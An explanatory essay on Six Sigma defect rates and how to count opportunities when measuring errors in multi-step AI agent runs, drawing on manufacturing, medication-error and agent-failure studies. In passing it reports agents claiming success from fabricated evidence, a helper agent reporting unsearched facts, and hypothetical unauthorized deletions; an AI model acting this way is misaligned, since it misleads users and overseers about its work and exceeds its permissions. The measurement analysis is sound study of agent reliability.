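# Six Sigma and defects per million opportunities as a frame for multi-step AI agent work

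## The Six Sigma convention and how opportunities are counted

Six Sigma is a set of methods for reducing defects in manufacturing and other repeated work. Motorola introduced it in 1986, and General Electric and many other large firms adopted it over the following decade. Its best-known target is 3.4 defects per million opportunities. An opportunity is a place in a product or process where a defect could occur and where somebody would check for one. "Sigma" is the Greek letter statisticians use for the standard deviation, which measures how widely a process's output spreads around its average. The "six" is the number of standard deviations between that average and the nearest limit of acceptable output.

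An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in a loop, such as calling tools, and reading the results. A step is one turn of that loop, with the model's reasoning and one action, and a trajectory is the full record of the steps and their results in one run. A long task can take hundreds of steps, and a single bad one can spoil the result. Electronics makers faced a similar problem decades ago. A circuit board may have a thousand solder joints, and even if each is very likely sound, the board may still fail fairly often. Stating quality per joint as well as per board gave makers a rate they could compare between large and small boards. A rate per step would allow the same comparison between short and long agent tasks, if a step is a sensible unit to count.

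### Smith's observation

In 1981, some years before Six Sigma had a name, Motorola launched a drive for a tenfold improvement in its products and services, according to *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1988 Recipient Motorola Inc* (2017), a page from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the award. Bill Smith, a reliability engineer at Motorola, saw systems fail at substantially higher rates than the final product tests had predicted, according to a 2000 Quality Digest article by John Ramberg, an engineering statistician.

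Smith found that products workers had to repair during manufacture failed more often early in their use than products that needed no repair, although all of them had passed inspection before shipping. Motorola gave him its CEO Quality Award in 1986 for correlating early-life reliability in the field with the total defects found in manufacturing, according to WordDisk's *Bill Smith (Motorola engineer)*. A plausible explanation is that a repair fixes the fault the inspector found but leaves the ones nobody was looking for.

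*Six-sigma design (quality control)* (Smith, 1993), an article in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes how Motorola turned this into a policy based on two conclusions. The first was that a factory builds a product fastest and most cheaply if it makes no mistakes along the way. The second was that if nobody can find a defect while building the product, the customer probably won't find one either. On this view, a defect counts against the process even if the factory repairs it and the finished product passes its test.

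Ramberg reports that Smith suggested two causes for the gap between the tests and the field. The first was complexity. When a system needs all of its many components to work, the chance that it works falls quickly as components are added, unless each one is close to perfect. Wernher von Braun had already made this point about the US space programme. The second cause was drift. No factory can keep the average of a process exactly on target, and when the average moves, a process with little margin produces many bad parts.

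Motorola's designers had until then allowed a margin of 25 percent. The figure is based on a natural spread of three standard deviations on either side of the process average, so a specification that allows four on either side leaves a quarter of the room spare. Smith wanted half the room spare, which takes six standard deviations on either side. Mikel Harry, a Motorola engineer who worked with Smith and later became the method's chief promoter, gives Smith's reasoning in a column for the trade website iSixSigma. Smith thought 25 percent was too little to absorb a sudden shift of the process, and he believed that the typical shift was about 1.5 standard deviations. A four-sigma process that shifts that far has only 2.5 standard deviations left between its average and the nearer limit.

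In the Process Excellence Network's *Motorola, change and the development of Six Sigma*, a former insider at Motorola's training arm says Smith's own managers would not listen to him. In 1985 Smith took the idea to the chief executive, Bob Galvin, and the next year Motorola put 14,000 engineers through a three-day course on designing products that a factory can make reliably. Smith writes that from 1987 the company required its designers to adopt tolerance limits of plus or minus six sigma. Motorola won the Baldrige award in 1988.

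Ramberg relays Harry's account that Motorola hit a "five sigma wall" on the way to six sigma. The company could reach three sigma by controlling its own processes and four or five by educating its suppliers, but reaching six required redesigning products so that ordinary variation in parts and assembly mattered less.

### Units, defects and opportunities

Quality engineers count three things. A unit is whatever the factory delivers and inspects, such as a circuit board. A defect is the failure of one characteristic of a unit to meet its specification, so a single board can have several. Opportunities, in the sense already given, are the places on the unit where a defect could occur and where an inspector would look for it. From these counts come two rates:

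- Defects per unit = defects ÷ units
- Defects per million opportunities (DPMO) = defects ÷ (units × opportunities per unit) × 1,000,000

Yield is the share of units with no defects. Engineers also measure yield for a single stage of a process, and multiply the yields of successive stages to get the rolled throughput yield.

Suppose a factory makes 500 boards with 1,000 solder joints each, and its inspectors find 25 bad joints. There were 500 × 1,000 = 500,000 opportunities, so the rate is 25 ÷ 500,000 × 1,000,000 = 50 DPMO. The same 25 defects come to 25 ÷ 500 = 0.05 defects per board, or one for every twenty boards. A customer who buys whole boards may find that rate much less impressive than 50 DPMO.

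Neither rate determines the yield. If each of the 25 bad joints is on a different board, 25 boards are defective and the yield is 95 percent. If all 25 are on one board that went through a faulty oven, the yield is 99.8 percent. The DPMO is 50 in both cases. Engineers therefore have to assume how defects are distributed to calculate a yield from a defect rate, and they usually assume that defects occur independently of one another.

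It also matters what the million refers to, and published accounts of Motorola's target disagree. NIST gives it as 3.4 defects per million products, while Motorola's account in Quality magazine gives it as 3.4 per million opportunities. For a board with 1,000 joints, each counted as one opportunity, these targets differ by a factor of a thousand. A rate of 3.4 defects per million joints means about 3,400 defects per million boards, or roughly one for every 294 boards. The per-opportunity version became standard, and it is much easier to meet.

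### From six standard deviations to 3.4 per million

The number 3.4 comes from a model of a quantity that varies continuously, such as the width of a shaft or the resistance of a component. The model assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the upper and lower specification limits are equally far from a target value. The derivation then takes four steps.

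1. Make the process precise enough that each limit lies six standard deviations (6σ) from the target.
2. Suppose that over months of production the process average drifts by 1.5σ towards one of the limits. That limit is now 6 − 1.5 = 4.5σ from the average. The other is 7.5σ away.
3. Look up the share of a normal distribution that lies more than 4.5σ above its average. It is 0.0000034, or 3.4 per million.
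4. Ignore the far side, where the share beyond 7.5σ is about three in a hundred trillion.

Without the drift in the second step, the process stays centred and about one part per billion falls beyond each limit, as Ramberg notes in Quality Digest. That makes two per billion in total, or 0.002 per million. The allowance for drift therefore raises the expected defect rate by a factor of about 1,700. An ordinary table of the normal distribution gives the smaller number for "six sigma", and people new to the subject often suspect a misprint.

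The same reasoning gives a defect rate for any other margin. If Φ stands for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point, then

DPMO = 1,000,000 × (1 − Φ(sigma level − 1.5))

and the usual conversion table follows. The last column, for comparison, gives a process that stays on target, with both tails included.

| Sigma level | Distance to nearest limit after the shift | DPMO by convention | Defects per million if centred |
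|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5σ | 308,538 | 45,500 |
| 3 | 1.5σ | 66,807 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 2.5σ | 6,210 | 63 |
| 5 | 3.5σ | 233 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 4.5σ | 3.4 | 0.002 |

Each one-sigma improvement cuts defects by a larger factor than the one before. Moving from three sigma to four cuts them by a factor of about 11, from four to five by 27, and from five to six by nearly 70. So a report that a process has improved "by one sigma" means little without the starting point.

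Most people who quote a sigma level today use the formula backwards. They count defects, calculate the DPMO, and look up the matching sigma level in the table. When an inspector only marks each solder joint good or bad, there is no average or standard deviation to calculate, so the sigma level only restates the defect rate. The boards in the example, at 50 DPMO, are at about 5.4 sigma. If the factory instead counts each whole board as one opportunity, and the 25 defects are on 25 different boards, the same production run is at about 3.1 sigma.

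### The dispute over the 1.5-sigma shift

Statisticians have argued for more than thirty years about whether the 1.5-sigma shift has any basis. One of Harry's defenses, in his iSixSigma column, is that he and his colleagues concluded from data on a wide range of electronic devices that the initial capability of a process tends to erode over time. The column gives none of the data. It also says that a process must have six-sigma capability in the short term to have four-sigma capability in the long term, but a shift of 1.5 would leave 4.5. A one-sided tail at four standard deviations is about 32 per million, more than nine times the usual Six Sigma figure of 3.4 per million.

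In another iSixSigma column, Harry says that random sampling error alone can account for the shift. Sampling error can indeed make a process look more consistent than it is. If an engineer estimates the standard deviation of a process from 30 parts, those parts may happen to vary less than usual. At a 99.5 percent confidence limit, the true standard deviation could be 1.49 times the estimate, and an apparent margin of six would then really be about four. With 100 parts the factor is only 1.22, which leaves a margin of about 4.9. The correction depends on the sample size and on how cautious the engineer wants to be, and it is hard to see why it should be 1.5 everywhere. In a further iSixSigma column, Harry applies the shift only to single opportunities, never to whole products, and only under certain engineering conditions.

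The quality engineer Davis Bothe offered a different justification in 2002, based on the limited sensitivity of control charts. A control chart plots the averages of small samples from a process over time, and an average outside the chart's limits triggers an investigation. With samples of four parts, the customary limits lie 1.5σ from the centre line. If the process average shifts by 0.5σ, each new sample average has only about a 2 percent chance of falling outside the limits. For a shift of 1σ, the chance is about 16 percent. Shifts of this size can go unnoticed for a long time, so a prudent engineer allows for them.

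At a shift of 1.5σ, though, each sample has a 50 percent chance of revealing the shift, so the chart takes two samples on average to catch it. The conversion table assumes that the process moves 1.5σ and stays there. In a factory that watches its charts, a process might spend a tenth of its time shifted, which would make the long-run rate about 0.34 per million. Bothe's argument supports an allowance for drift of up to roughly 1.5σ, but it gives much less support to 3.4 per million as a forecast.

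Donald Wheeler, a statistician who has written about process control for decades, rejects the allowance outright. Wheeler (2026), in *The Problem With Sigma Levels*, calls the shift "completely without foundation in either theory or practice". His main reason is that processes outside statistical control do not move by any standard amount. One of his examples has sample averages that range from 5 sigma below the overall average to 10 sigma above it, and he mentions a client whose process shifted by up to 30. A correction of 1.5 would have done nothing for any of them. (Wheeler puts the Six Sigma rate at 6.8 per million, which is the figure for both tails of a centred process with limits at 4.5σ. A process that has drifted to one side has only one tail to worry about, and 3.4 is the right number for it.)

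Some critics think the 1.5-sigma shift began as a sensible idea that later users misread. Rip Stauffer, in a comment under Wheeler's article, says that Harry told Motorola's engineers to shift their inputs by 1.5 sigma in simulations, as a worst case, to see whether a design could survive it. An insider in the online forum thread *What is the conversion for PPM defects vs. Sigma Equivalents?* gives a similar account, tracing the confusion to a Motorola document, "Our Six Sigma Challenge". The document claimed that a six-sigma design would be so robust that even a 1.5-sigma shift would produce only about three defects per million. Both accounts are second-hand recollections, and neither is strong evidence alone, but they fit what Harry says about Smith's original concern, which was how much cushion a design needs. If they are right, 3.4 defects per million was meant as a worst-case rate, and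 the industry came to define six sigma by it as though it were the normal rate.

P. R. Tadikamalla had raised a narrower objection in 1994. According to Ramberg's summary in Quality Digest, he showed that other combinations of process spread and process shift also produce 3.4 defects per million. For example, a process with limits at 5σ that drifts by 0.5σ has the same 4.5σ left on the near side as a 6σ process that drifts by 1.5σ, and so does one with limits at 5.5σ that drifts by 1σ. A process that never drifts needs limits at only about 4.65σ. A factory that measures 3.4 defects per million therefore cannot conclude that it has a six-sigma process, because it may have a less precise process that drifts less.

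Douglas Montgomery and William Woodall, two academic statisticians, are less critical of the 3.4 figure. *An Overview of Six Sigma* (2008), which they wrote together, discusses the statistical methods behind the programme, and Montgomery's *The Contributions of Six Sigma to the Development of Statistical Thinking* (2014) restates their position on the figure. They consider the model behind it "probably wrong (as are all models)" but useful because it gets an organisation to concentrate on reducing variation. They also report that followers of the quality theorist W. Edwards Deming, who dislike numerical targets on principle, reject Six Sigma because it has one.

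Ramberg's reply to the critics is the most candid from the defenders' side. He concedes that a shift of 1.5 standard deviations may be a bit large, but says it is even more ridiculous to assume a factory can keep a process exactly on target. He points out that the standard deviation in a capability study comes from parts made close together in time. Over the long run, different operators, materials and operating conditions add variation that the study doesn't capture, and the shift is meant to account for it. That seems right, and it justifies some allowance, but it doesn't explain why every process in every industry should get the same one.

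Wheeler and Ramberg also disagree about the shape of the curve. Wheeler says that the normal distribution gives worst-case estimates in most cases. Ramberg says that other realistic distributions predict many more defects, which would strengthen the defenders' case for wide margins. Wheeler's own worked example favours Ramberg. Wheeler fits three standard curves to 250 skewed measurements, and all three match the bulk of the data tolerably well. The upper limit is about 6.2 standard deviations above the average, and the curves put 1,870, 257 and 39 parts per million beyond it. The normal curve would put practically nothing there, and only about 1.4 parts per million even with the 1.5-sigma shift.

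Wheeler draws a different conclusion from these figures, one that undermines both sides. The three estimates differ by a factor of almost 48, and nobody can tell from the data which is right, because no measurement lies near the limit. A defect rate calculated from the far tail of a curve depends mostly on the choice of curve. He advises against using sigma levels to represent defect rates, except for unshifted levels below three from processes that have proved predictable.

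The shift causes a separate problem when people start from counts. A 2001 article in Quality Digest gives the example of 400 shipped units, of which customers returned 10. That is 25,000 per million, or 3.47 sigma in the conversion table. But in an ordinary normal table, a margin of 3.47 standard deviations corresponds to about 0.03 percent defective, far below the observed 2.5 percent. According to the article, many statisticians regard this as taking undeserved credit for 1.5 sigma. The article's defense is that this objection is too narrow and that the shift is an attempt to make the model more realistic. That defense works when an engineer uses a short study of a process to predict a long production run. It works badly for returned goods, because they already reflect the long run, including any drift, and adding 1.5 credits the factory with a short-term precision that nobody has measured.

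The dispute over the shift affects very little about DPMO itself. A factory that divides defects by opportunities gets the same rate whether the right shift is 1.5, 0.5 or zero. The dispute is about how to convert that rate into a sigma level, and why 3.4 rather than some other small number should mark excellence. For work with no measurable quantity like a width or a resistance, the plain rate is safer to quote.

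### Fixing the count

A weak point of DPMO is its denominator, the number of opportunities. Defects are usually fairly easy to recognise, but how many opportunities a product contains is partly a matter of choice, so practitioners have rules to prevent misleading counts.

The main rule is to count only characteristics that matter to the customer, which Six Sigma literature calls critical-to-quality characteristics. ISO 13053-1, the 2011 international standard for Six Sigma projects, includes the number of these characteristics in the denominator of its DPMO formula. On a circuit board, a solder joint that carries a signal counts, but the shade of the serial number's ink normally does not, even though a printer could get it wrong.

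An opportunity should also be something that somebody inspects. A joint that nobody checks cannot add to the recorded defects, so including it only makes the rate look better. If the inspectors in the earlier example could see just 400 of the 1,000 joints on each board, the correct rate for their 25 defects would be 25 ÷ (500 × 400) × 1,000,000 = 125 DPMO, and they would not know the condition of the other 600 joints. Inspection costs money, which is one reason companies with similar products count different numbers of opportunities.

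The count also depends on how finely the work is divided. A solder joint can fail because it has too little solder, because it has so much that it touches the next joint, or because the metal never bonded. Counting each of these as a separate opportunity would lower the example's rate from 50 DPMO to about 17. The usual practice is to count the joint once, however many ways it can fail. The electronics industry wrote conventions of this kind into two standards, IPC-7912 for finished board assemblies and IPC-9261 for boards still in production, which base the count on the components on the board, their placement and their soldered connections. Following the same standard lets factories compare their rates, which they generally can't do if each invents its own way of counting.

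The people responsible should set the number of opportunities per unit before they start measuring and not change it afterwards. Otherwise, a manager under pressure can lower the defect rate just by counting more opportunities. If the factory adds 4,000 trivial opportunities to each of the 500 boards, such as the legibility of each printed character, and inspectors find no defects in them, the same 25 bad joints give 10 DPMO instead of 50. The sigma level rises from about 5.4 to about 5.8. With 14,706 opportunities per board, the rate would be 3.4 DPMO and the factory could claim Six Sigma, even though it would still ship one bad joint for every twenty boards.

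Defects per unit doesn't depend on how opportunities are counted. If a report gives defects per unit alongside DPMO, the number of opportunities per unit, and a list of those opportunities, readers can see where an improvement came from.

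## Treating an agent's step as an opportunity

The number of steps in an agent's run isn't fixed in advance, unlike the number of solder joints on a circuit board, which the design sets before production. Two agents may finish the same task in 20 steps and in 200, and one agent may take a different number on each attempt. If each step counts as an opportunity, the denominator of DPMO depends on how many steps the agent takes, so its defect rate can improve when it takes more steps, even if it fails just as often.

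### One agent at three sigma levels

In this example, an agent fails half its runs on a task that takes 100 tool calls and 100,000 tokens. A tool call is a request to another program, such as a search engine or a file editor. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, usually a word or part of one. The example assumes that an error is equally likely at every point in the run and that the first error ends the run.

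Counted per run, the agent has 500,000 defects per million opportunities. The rate per call, p, follows from the fact that a run succeeds only if all 100 calls are free of errors:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.0069

With 100,000 in place of 100, the rate per token comes to about 0.0000069.

| What counts as an opportunity | Opportunities in a full run | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
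| Run | 1 | 500,000 | 1.5 |
| Tool call | 100 | 6,900 | 4.0 |
| Token | 100,000 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

All three rows describe the same agent and the same failed runs. Even a score of 1.5 sigma overstates the agent's performance, because a process that fails half the time scores zero before the conventional 1.5-sigma shift is added.

Only calls the agent actually made count as opportunities. Failed runs stop early, so the average run makes only about 72 of the 100 calls. Dividing half a failure per run by 72 calls again gives about 6,900 DPMO. Using all 100 calls would give 5,000 DPMO, which is too low.

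If the agent makes 100 extra read-only calls in each run, such as listing a folder's contents, and these never go wrong, it still fails half its runs, but its rate per call falls to about 3,500 DPMO, or 4.2 sigma. With 900 extra calls, the rate is about 690 DPMO, or 4.7 sigma. Tokens are even easier to add. If each token counted as an opportunity and the agent wrote about 204,000 per run instead of 100,000, it would reach 3.4 DPMO, and its developer could claim Six Sigma for an agent that still fails half its runs. A wordy agent can inflate the count without anyone deciding to pad it, as a factory manager would have to.

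### From the token to the whole task

A usable unit needs a definition of a defect and a way to check for one, and the agent should not be able to change the number of units by working differently.

Tokens are a poor choice of opportunity by all of these criteria. It rarely makes sense to call a single token wrong, because the same correct answer can begin with many different words. A wrong digit in an account number is an exception, but most errors lie in what a whole sentence claims. Nobody inspects tokens one at a time. The number of tokens also depends on how long a model reasons before it acts and how it splits up text.

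Software can easily check whether a tool call names a real tool, supplies the right kind of input and returns without an error. It is much harder to judge whether the agent should have made the call. A search that finds nothing may have been sensible, and a command can run without an error in the wrong folder. The agent also has a lot of control over the number of opportunities. One script can do the work of fifty separate commands, so an agent that writes scripts has fewer opportunities than one that runs commands one by one. If both make the same number of mistakes, the agent that writes scripts gets the worse score.

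A turn includes the model's reasoning as well as its action. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit for coding agents that work through a command line. With this unit, a false belief counts as an error even if the command that follows it is valid, but somebody has to read the reasoning to find it. The number of turns also depends on the scaffold, the software that runs the loop and passes results back to the model, because some scaffolds allow several tool calls in a turn and others only one.

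*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides trajectories into spans. A span is an unbroken stretch of work towards one local goal, such as comparing two candidate answers. A new span begins when the agent changes what it is searching for, which candidates or period it is considering, or what it is trying to verify. Retries and reworded queries stay in the same span. If each span counts as one opportunity, an agent can therefore add opportunities by wandering to new search targets, but not by repeating itself. Of the two frameworks in the paper, MiroFlow generally produced longer trajectories with more spans than OAgent did, but OAgent sometimes made many tool calls even in its shorter runs. The ranking of two agents could therefore depend on whether spans or tool calls are counted as opportunities.

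Subtasks may be better or worse than spans, depending on who writes the list. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Lyzr employees about Lyzr's own system, counts each "atomic action" as an opportunity and each incorrect output as a defect. An action is atomic if it can't usefully be split further, its output can be checked objectively, and its input allows only one correct output. This careful definition excludes a good deal of ordinary work. One of the paper's three business uses is sorting customer-support tickets into queues, where the paper attributes disagreement between its models to "subjective routing decisions". Some tickets probably have no single correct queue.

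In that system a planning module splits each task into atomic actions, so the system under test sets its own denominator. Patel and colleagues give a single small model an error rate of 5 percent per action both before and after the planner has split the task. This is odd, because each piece should be less likely to fail if it is really smaller than the original. If the author of the task writes the list of subtasks before any agent starts, the system no longer sets its own denominator.

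The whole task is easy to define and check, and an agent cannot split one task into two. Zhao and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks graded by automatic tests of the computer's final state, with no credit for intermediate steps. But a rate per task doesn't account for task size, so an agent that fails 10 percent of its five-minute tasks gets the same score as one that fails 10 percent of its five-day tasks.

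### Error spans in research agents

Wang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web and combining what they find. They ran 465 questions from three public benchmarks through three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks, producing 2,790 trajectories. Two language models from different families proposed error spans for each trajectory. Two experts from a pool of seven then read the whole trajectory and accepted, rejected or added labels. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the error rates depend on who did the labelling.

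By their definition, an error span introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalizes a bad judgment that affects the route to the answer. The judgment may be mistaken, unsupported, contradicted by the evidence or premature. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects do not count.

They also assigned every span to one of eight stages of work, and for each stage divided the error spans by all the spans. That is a defect rate per opportunity, and it converts directly into the Six Sigma units:

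| Stage | Share of spans with an error | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2.9% | 29,000 | 3.4 |
| Finalization | 51.8% | 518,000 | 1.5 |
| Decision-making | 60.5% | 605,000 | 1.2 |

Retrieval (searching for and opening sources) accounted for more spans than any other stage and had the lowest error rate. The agents made most of their errors when choosing between candidates or writing up an answer.

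A single rate for the whole run therefore depends heavily on the mix of stages. At the rates in the table, an invented run with eight retrieval spans, one decision and one finalization would contain 1.36 error spans on average, or about 136,000 DPMO. Adding ten retrieval spans would raise the expected number of error spans to 1.65 but lower the rate to about 82,000 DPMO.

At least one error span appeared in 97.3 percent of failed runs and 36.9 percent of successful ones. Error spans made up 17.4 percent of all spans in failed runs and 6.3 percent in successful runs, which puts the agents between 2.4 and 3.0 sigma per span. The published totals imply that roughly half the runs failed, which is about 1.5 sigma per run.

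In one successful run, the agents reached the right answer through a bad process. The question asked for the title of an essay, and one clue was that its author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A helper agent reported a historian with seven such talks, although the record contains no searches by that helper. The main agent then declared all the clues verified and gave the correct title. Under Bill Smith's rule at Motorola, this would still be a defect. The corrected mistakes that Wang and colleagues leave out would also count, so their rates are lower than his rule would give.

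Their rates may also be too high in another respect, because one mistake can produce several error spans. One question described a snooker match through a list of clues, and the agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking them all. It then called this match a strong candidate, used a fact about the winner to satisfy a clue about the loser, and finished on the same wrong match. The annotators marked four of the eight spans as errors, which gives the run 500,000 DPMO. If the whole chain counts as one defect, the premature choice, just as a bad solder joint counts once, the rate is 125,000 DPMO.

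Labelling at this level of detail is expensive, and automated auditors did it poorly in tests. On a subset of 1,000 runs, the best one correctly identified the first error span only 24.1 percent of the time.

### Errors and failures at the command line

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three things that a simple defect count combines. An error is a problematic step, a failure is a wrong final result, and an unrecoverable error is one from which the agent did not recover in the rest of the run. They note that "unrecoverable" describes only what they observed, and that recovery may still have been possible.

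The paper covers 1,794 runs by seven models in three scaffolds on 89 tasks, with more than 63,000 steps. Of the runs, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each trajectory and settled them. For the failed runs, the paper reports the two reviewers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. It was 0.83 for the cause of the error and at least 0.94 for the timing, on a version of the measure that gives partial credit for near misses. These figures are high, but both reviewers started from the same machine-written draft, which probably made their answers more alike.

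In each failed run, the annotators looked for the decisive error, the one that determined the failure. They also marked the step after which the agent did not recover and the first step at which the trouble became visible. In half the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, was past recovery by about step 12, and showed visible signs of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

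One run shows why it matters which step is recorded as the defect. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a code repository, the command failed silently, and the agent took the lack of output as success. It then built a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23. An inspector who looks for error messages would record a defect at step 23, while one who reads the agent's reasoning would record it at step 2. A third might mark nearly every step in between, since each put more files in the wrong place.

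Successful runs were not clean either. In 71 percent of them the agent made at least one error and recovered from it.

The paper gives no error rate per step, but its totals allow a rough estimate for decisive errors. Counting one per failed run, 1,184 errors over 63,000 steps is about 19,000 DPMO, or 3.6 sigma. But many of those steps came after the decisive error, which occurred at step 12 on average, while failed runs averaged 42 steps. Excluding the steps after the error, but keeping all the steps of successful runs, leaves about 27,000 steps and a rate of about 43,000 DPMO, or 3.2 sigma. Per run, the same agents were at 1.1 sigma. Counting the roughly 30 steps that an average failed run continues after its decisive error therefore more than halves the apparent error rate. None of these figures includes errors that agents repaired, so a rate for errors of every kind would be higher.

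These two studies labelled runs only from 2025 models. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but anyone counting those errors would face the same choices.

### Opportunities for error in human work

Human reliability analysis estimates how often the operators of power plants and similar systems make mistakes. Its basic quantity, the human error probability, is the number of errors of some kind divided by the number of opportunities for that error. According to Simon French of Manchester Business School, the field grew up in the 1960s and at first treated a person like any other component that might fail. *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* quotes Alan Swain, one of the field's founders, who defined an error as an action, or a failure to act, that exceeds some limit of acceptability. This definition is very close to a manufacturing specification with tolerances.

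The best-known method for predicting human error rates is THERP, which Swain and Guttmann described in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, first circulated for comment in 1980. An analyst breaks a job, such as calibrating an instrument, into small elements and gives each one an error probability. Because the analyst makes the list, an operator's extra movements at the controls don't count as additional opportunities for error.

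THERP's weakness is in the numerator, the number of errors. Swain and Guttmann concede that most of their probabilities are either extrapolations from related measurements, some only marginally related, or their own best judgment. They also warn that an analyst who assumes people will always do what they are told will produce estimates that are too optimistic.

Barker, Flynn and colleagues (2002), in *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities*, watched nurses give medicines in hospitals and nursing facilities in Georgia and Colorado. They counted each dose, given or omitted, as one opportunity. They found errors in 605 of 3,216 doses (19 percent), which is about 188,000 DPMO, or 2.4 sigma. A panel of physicians judged only 7 percent of the errors potentially harmful, and counting those alone would give about 13,000 DPMO.

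A dose is a good unit because the doctor's orders fix most of the count in advance and specify what a correct dose is. The rate still depends heavily on the definition of a defect. In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, a study of four wards in Paris, 27.6 percent of 1,501 opportunities had an error. Excluding wrong-time errors, the figure was 7.5 percent. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) lists the study by Barker and colleagues at 10.8 errors per 100 doses instead of 19. The compilers seem to have left out wrong-time errors, which were 43 percent of the total, since removing them lowers the rate to about 10.7.

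Some doses contain more than one error. In *Medication Errors in Vietnamese Hospitals*, 2,060 of 5,271 doses had at least one error, a rate of 39.1 percent, but the observers found 2,412 errors, or 45.8 per 100 doses. *Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil* counts a dose once in its overall rate, however many errors the dose contains. Either method is defensible, but hospitals can't be fairly compared unless they use the same one.

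The same scoring decisions come up with agents, and someone has to make them beforehand. A correct result can arrive too late, much like a dose given at the wrong time, and a single turn can contain both a false belief and a badly formed command.

### Errors that have no slot

A count of an agent's steps covers only what the agent did. If the agent never runs the tests the user asked for, no step in the trajectory contains that error. Skipping a difficult step also removes an error-prone opportunity from the count.

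The medication studies deal with this by starting from what should have happened. In the systematic review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, the denominator is all doses ordered plus any unordered doses given. A dose the nurse forgot is still on the order sheet, so it stays in the count. This matters because omissions were 30 percent of the errors that Barker and colleagues saw. For an agent, the equivalent of the order sheet is a list of the task's requirements.

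Zhao and colleagues attribute 14.9 percent of decisive errors to ignoring a stated requirement. They also tested whether a second model could detect a failing run from only the opening part of its trajectory. Given only the task's name, the model caught 3 percent of the runs that failed because a requirement was ignored. When given the core requirements, it caught 22 percent.

A wrong plan carried out correctly is harder still to assess step by step. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer list, and it deletes everyone who shares a surname with someone else. Every call is valid and does what the agent intended. The largest single cause of decisive errors in the command-line study, at 30.7 percent, was a false premise of this general kind, an unverified assumption about the task or the computer. The later reasoning was consistent with the premise, so comparing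 each step with the one before would find nothing wrong.

Work on human error offers less help here. In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) point out that risk assessments usually leave out errors of decision, because analysts find them difficult to imagine and have no method for estimating their probability from existing data. The medication studies have the same gap. Barker and colleagues define an error as a dose that differs from the order, so a nurse who faithfully gives the wrong prescription has made no error. For agents, it is sensible to count the plan as a separate opportunity for a defect, and to check it against what the user wanted rather than what the agent set out to do.

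The remaining case is an action outside the agent's authority, such as deleting a database that nobody asked it to touch. The hospital rule can count such actions, since an unordered dose adds one to both the errors and the opportunities. Unauthorized drugs were 4 percent of the errors in the study by Barker and colleagues. But DPMO gives every defect the same weight, so one deleted database in a million tool calls is 1 DPMO, well within the Six Sigma target. Unauthorized actions therefore need a separate count for each run, with a description of each action.

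It is also unclear what counts as an error. Swain and Guttmann limit their handbook to errors by people who intend to do the right thing, and they exclude deliberate harm. Agent failures do not always fit either category. In 26 percent of the failed command-line runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. That seems to be neither a slip nor sabotage, but a customer would want to know about it.

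### When two agents are comparable

A counting rule has to meet several conditions before a difference in DPMO between two agents means anything:

- Both agents work on the same tasks, and somebody lists the opportunities in each task before either agent starts.
- Each opportunity comes with a written definition of a defect. The definition settles in advance how to score late results, mistakes that the agent repaired, and several errors with one cause.
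- Something other than the agent does the checking, in the same way for both. Given how often agents fabricated success, their own reports are not an inspection.
- Required work that an agent skips, or never reaches because it stopped early, stays in the denominator and counts as a defect.
- If the opportunities differ much in risk, as retrieval and decision-making do, the comparison is within each kind. Otherwise the mix can decide the result.
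- Two people who apply the rule separately to the same run get nearly the same count, without starting from a shared draft.
- The failure rate per task and the number of opportunities per task appear next to the DPMO.

A quick way to test a proposed rule for counting opportunities is to add a hundred harmless read-only calls to a finished trajectory and count again. Defect rates per token, per call and per turn all fall. The rate per span should change little if the extra calls serve a goal the agent was already pursuing.

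A task's requirements work well as opportunities because their number doesn't depend on how many calls an agent makes. Suppose 500 tasks have 20 requirements each, and every requirement has its own test. An agent that misses 200 of the 10,000 requirements has a rate of 20,000 DPMO, and an agent that misses 150 has a rate of 15,000 DPMO, even if one made ten times as many calls as the other.

But a rule of this kind counts requirements, not steps, so it cannot show how many errors an agent made and repaired on the way. Counting those errors per turn or per span still requires reading trajectories. The resulting rates are safest for comparing two versions of one agent in the same scaffold, provided someone checks that the newer version isn't just taking more steps.

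## What a per-step defect rate implies for a long task

Rolled throughput yield is the probability that a unit passes every step of a process with no defect and no rework, calculated by multiplying the yields of the steps. The Six Sigma Handbook's *Estimating Process Yield* treats it as a summary of the DPMO data for a whole process or product. We can calculate an agent's success rate on a task in the same way, by subtracting its error rate at each step from one and multiplying the results.

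### Steps with different yields

Minitab's *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?*, a help page for a statistics program, uses a label maker as its example. Of 1,000 labels, 950 come out of printing in acceptable condition. Of those 950, 800 survive laminating, and of those 800, 700 survive cutting. The three yields are about 95, 84 and 88 percent, and their product is

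950/1,000 × 800/950 × 700/800 = 700/1,000 = 70 percent

The intermediate counts cancel, so the product of the yields is exactly the share of labels that passed every step. This holds even if a badly printed label is also harder to laminate, because each yield covers only the labels that passed the earlier steps.

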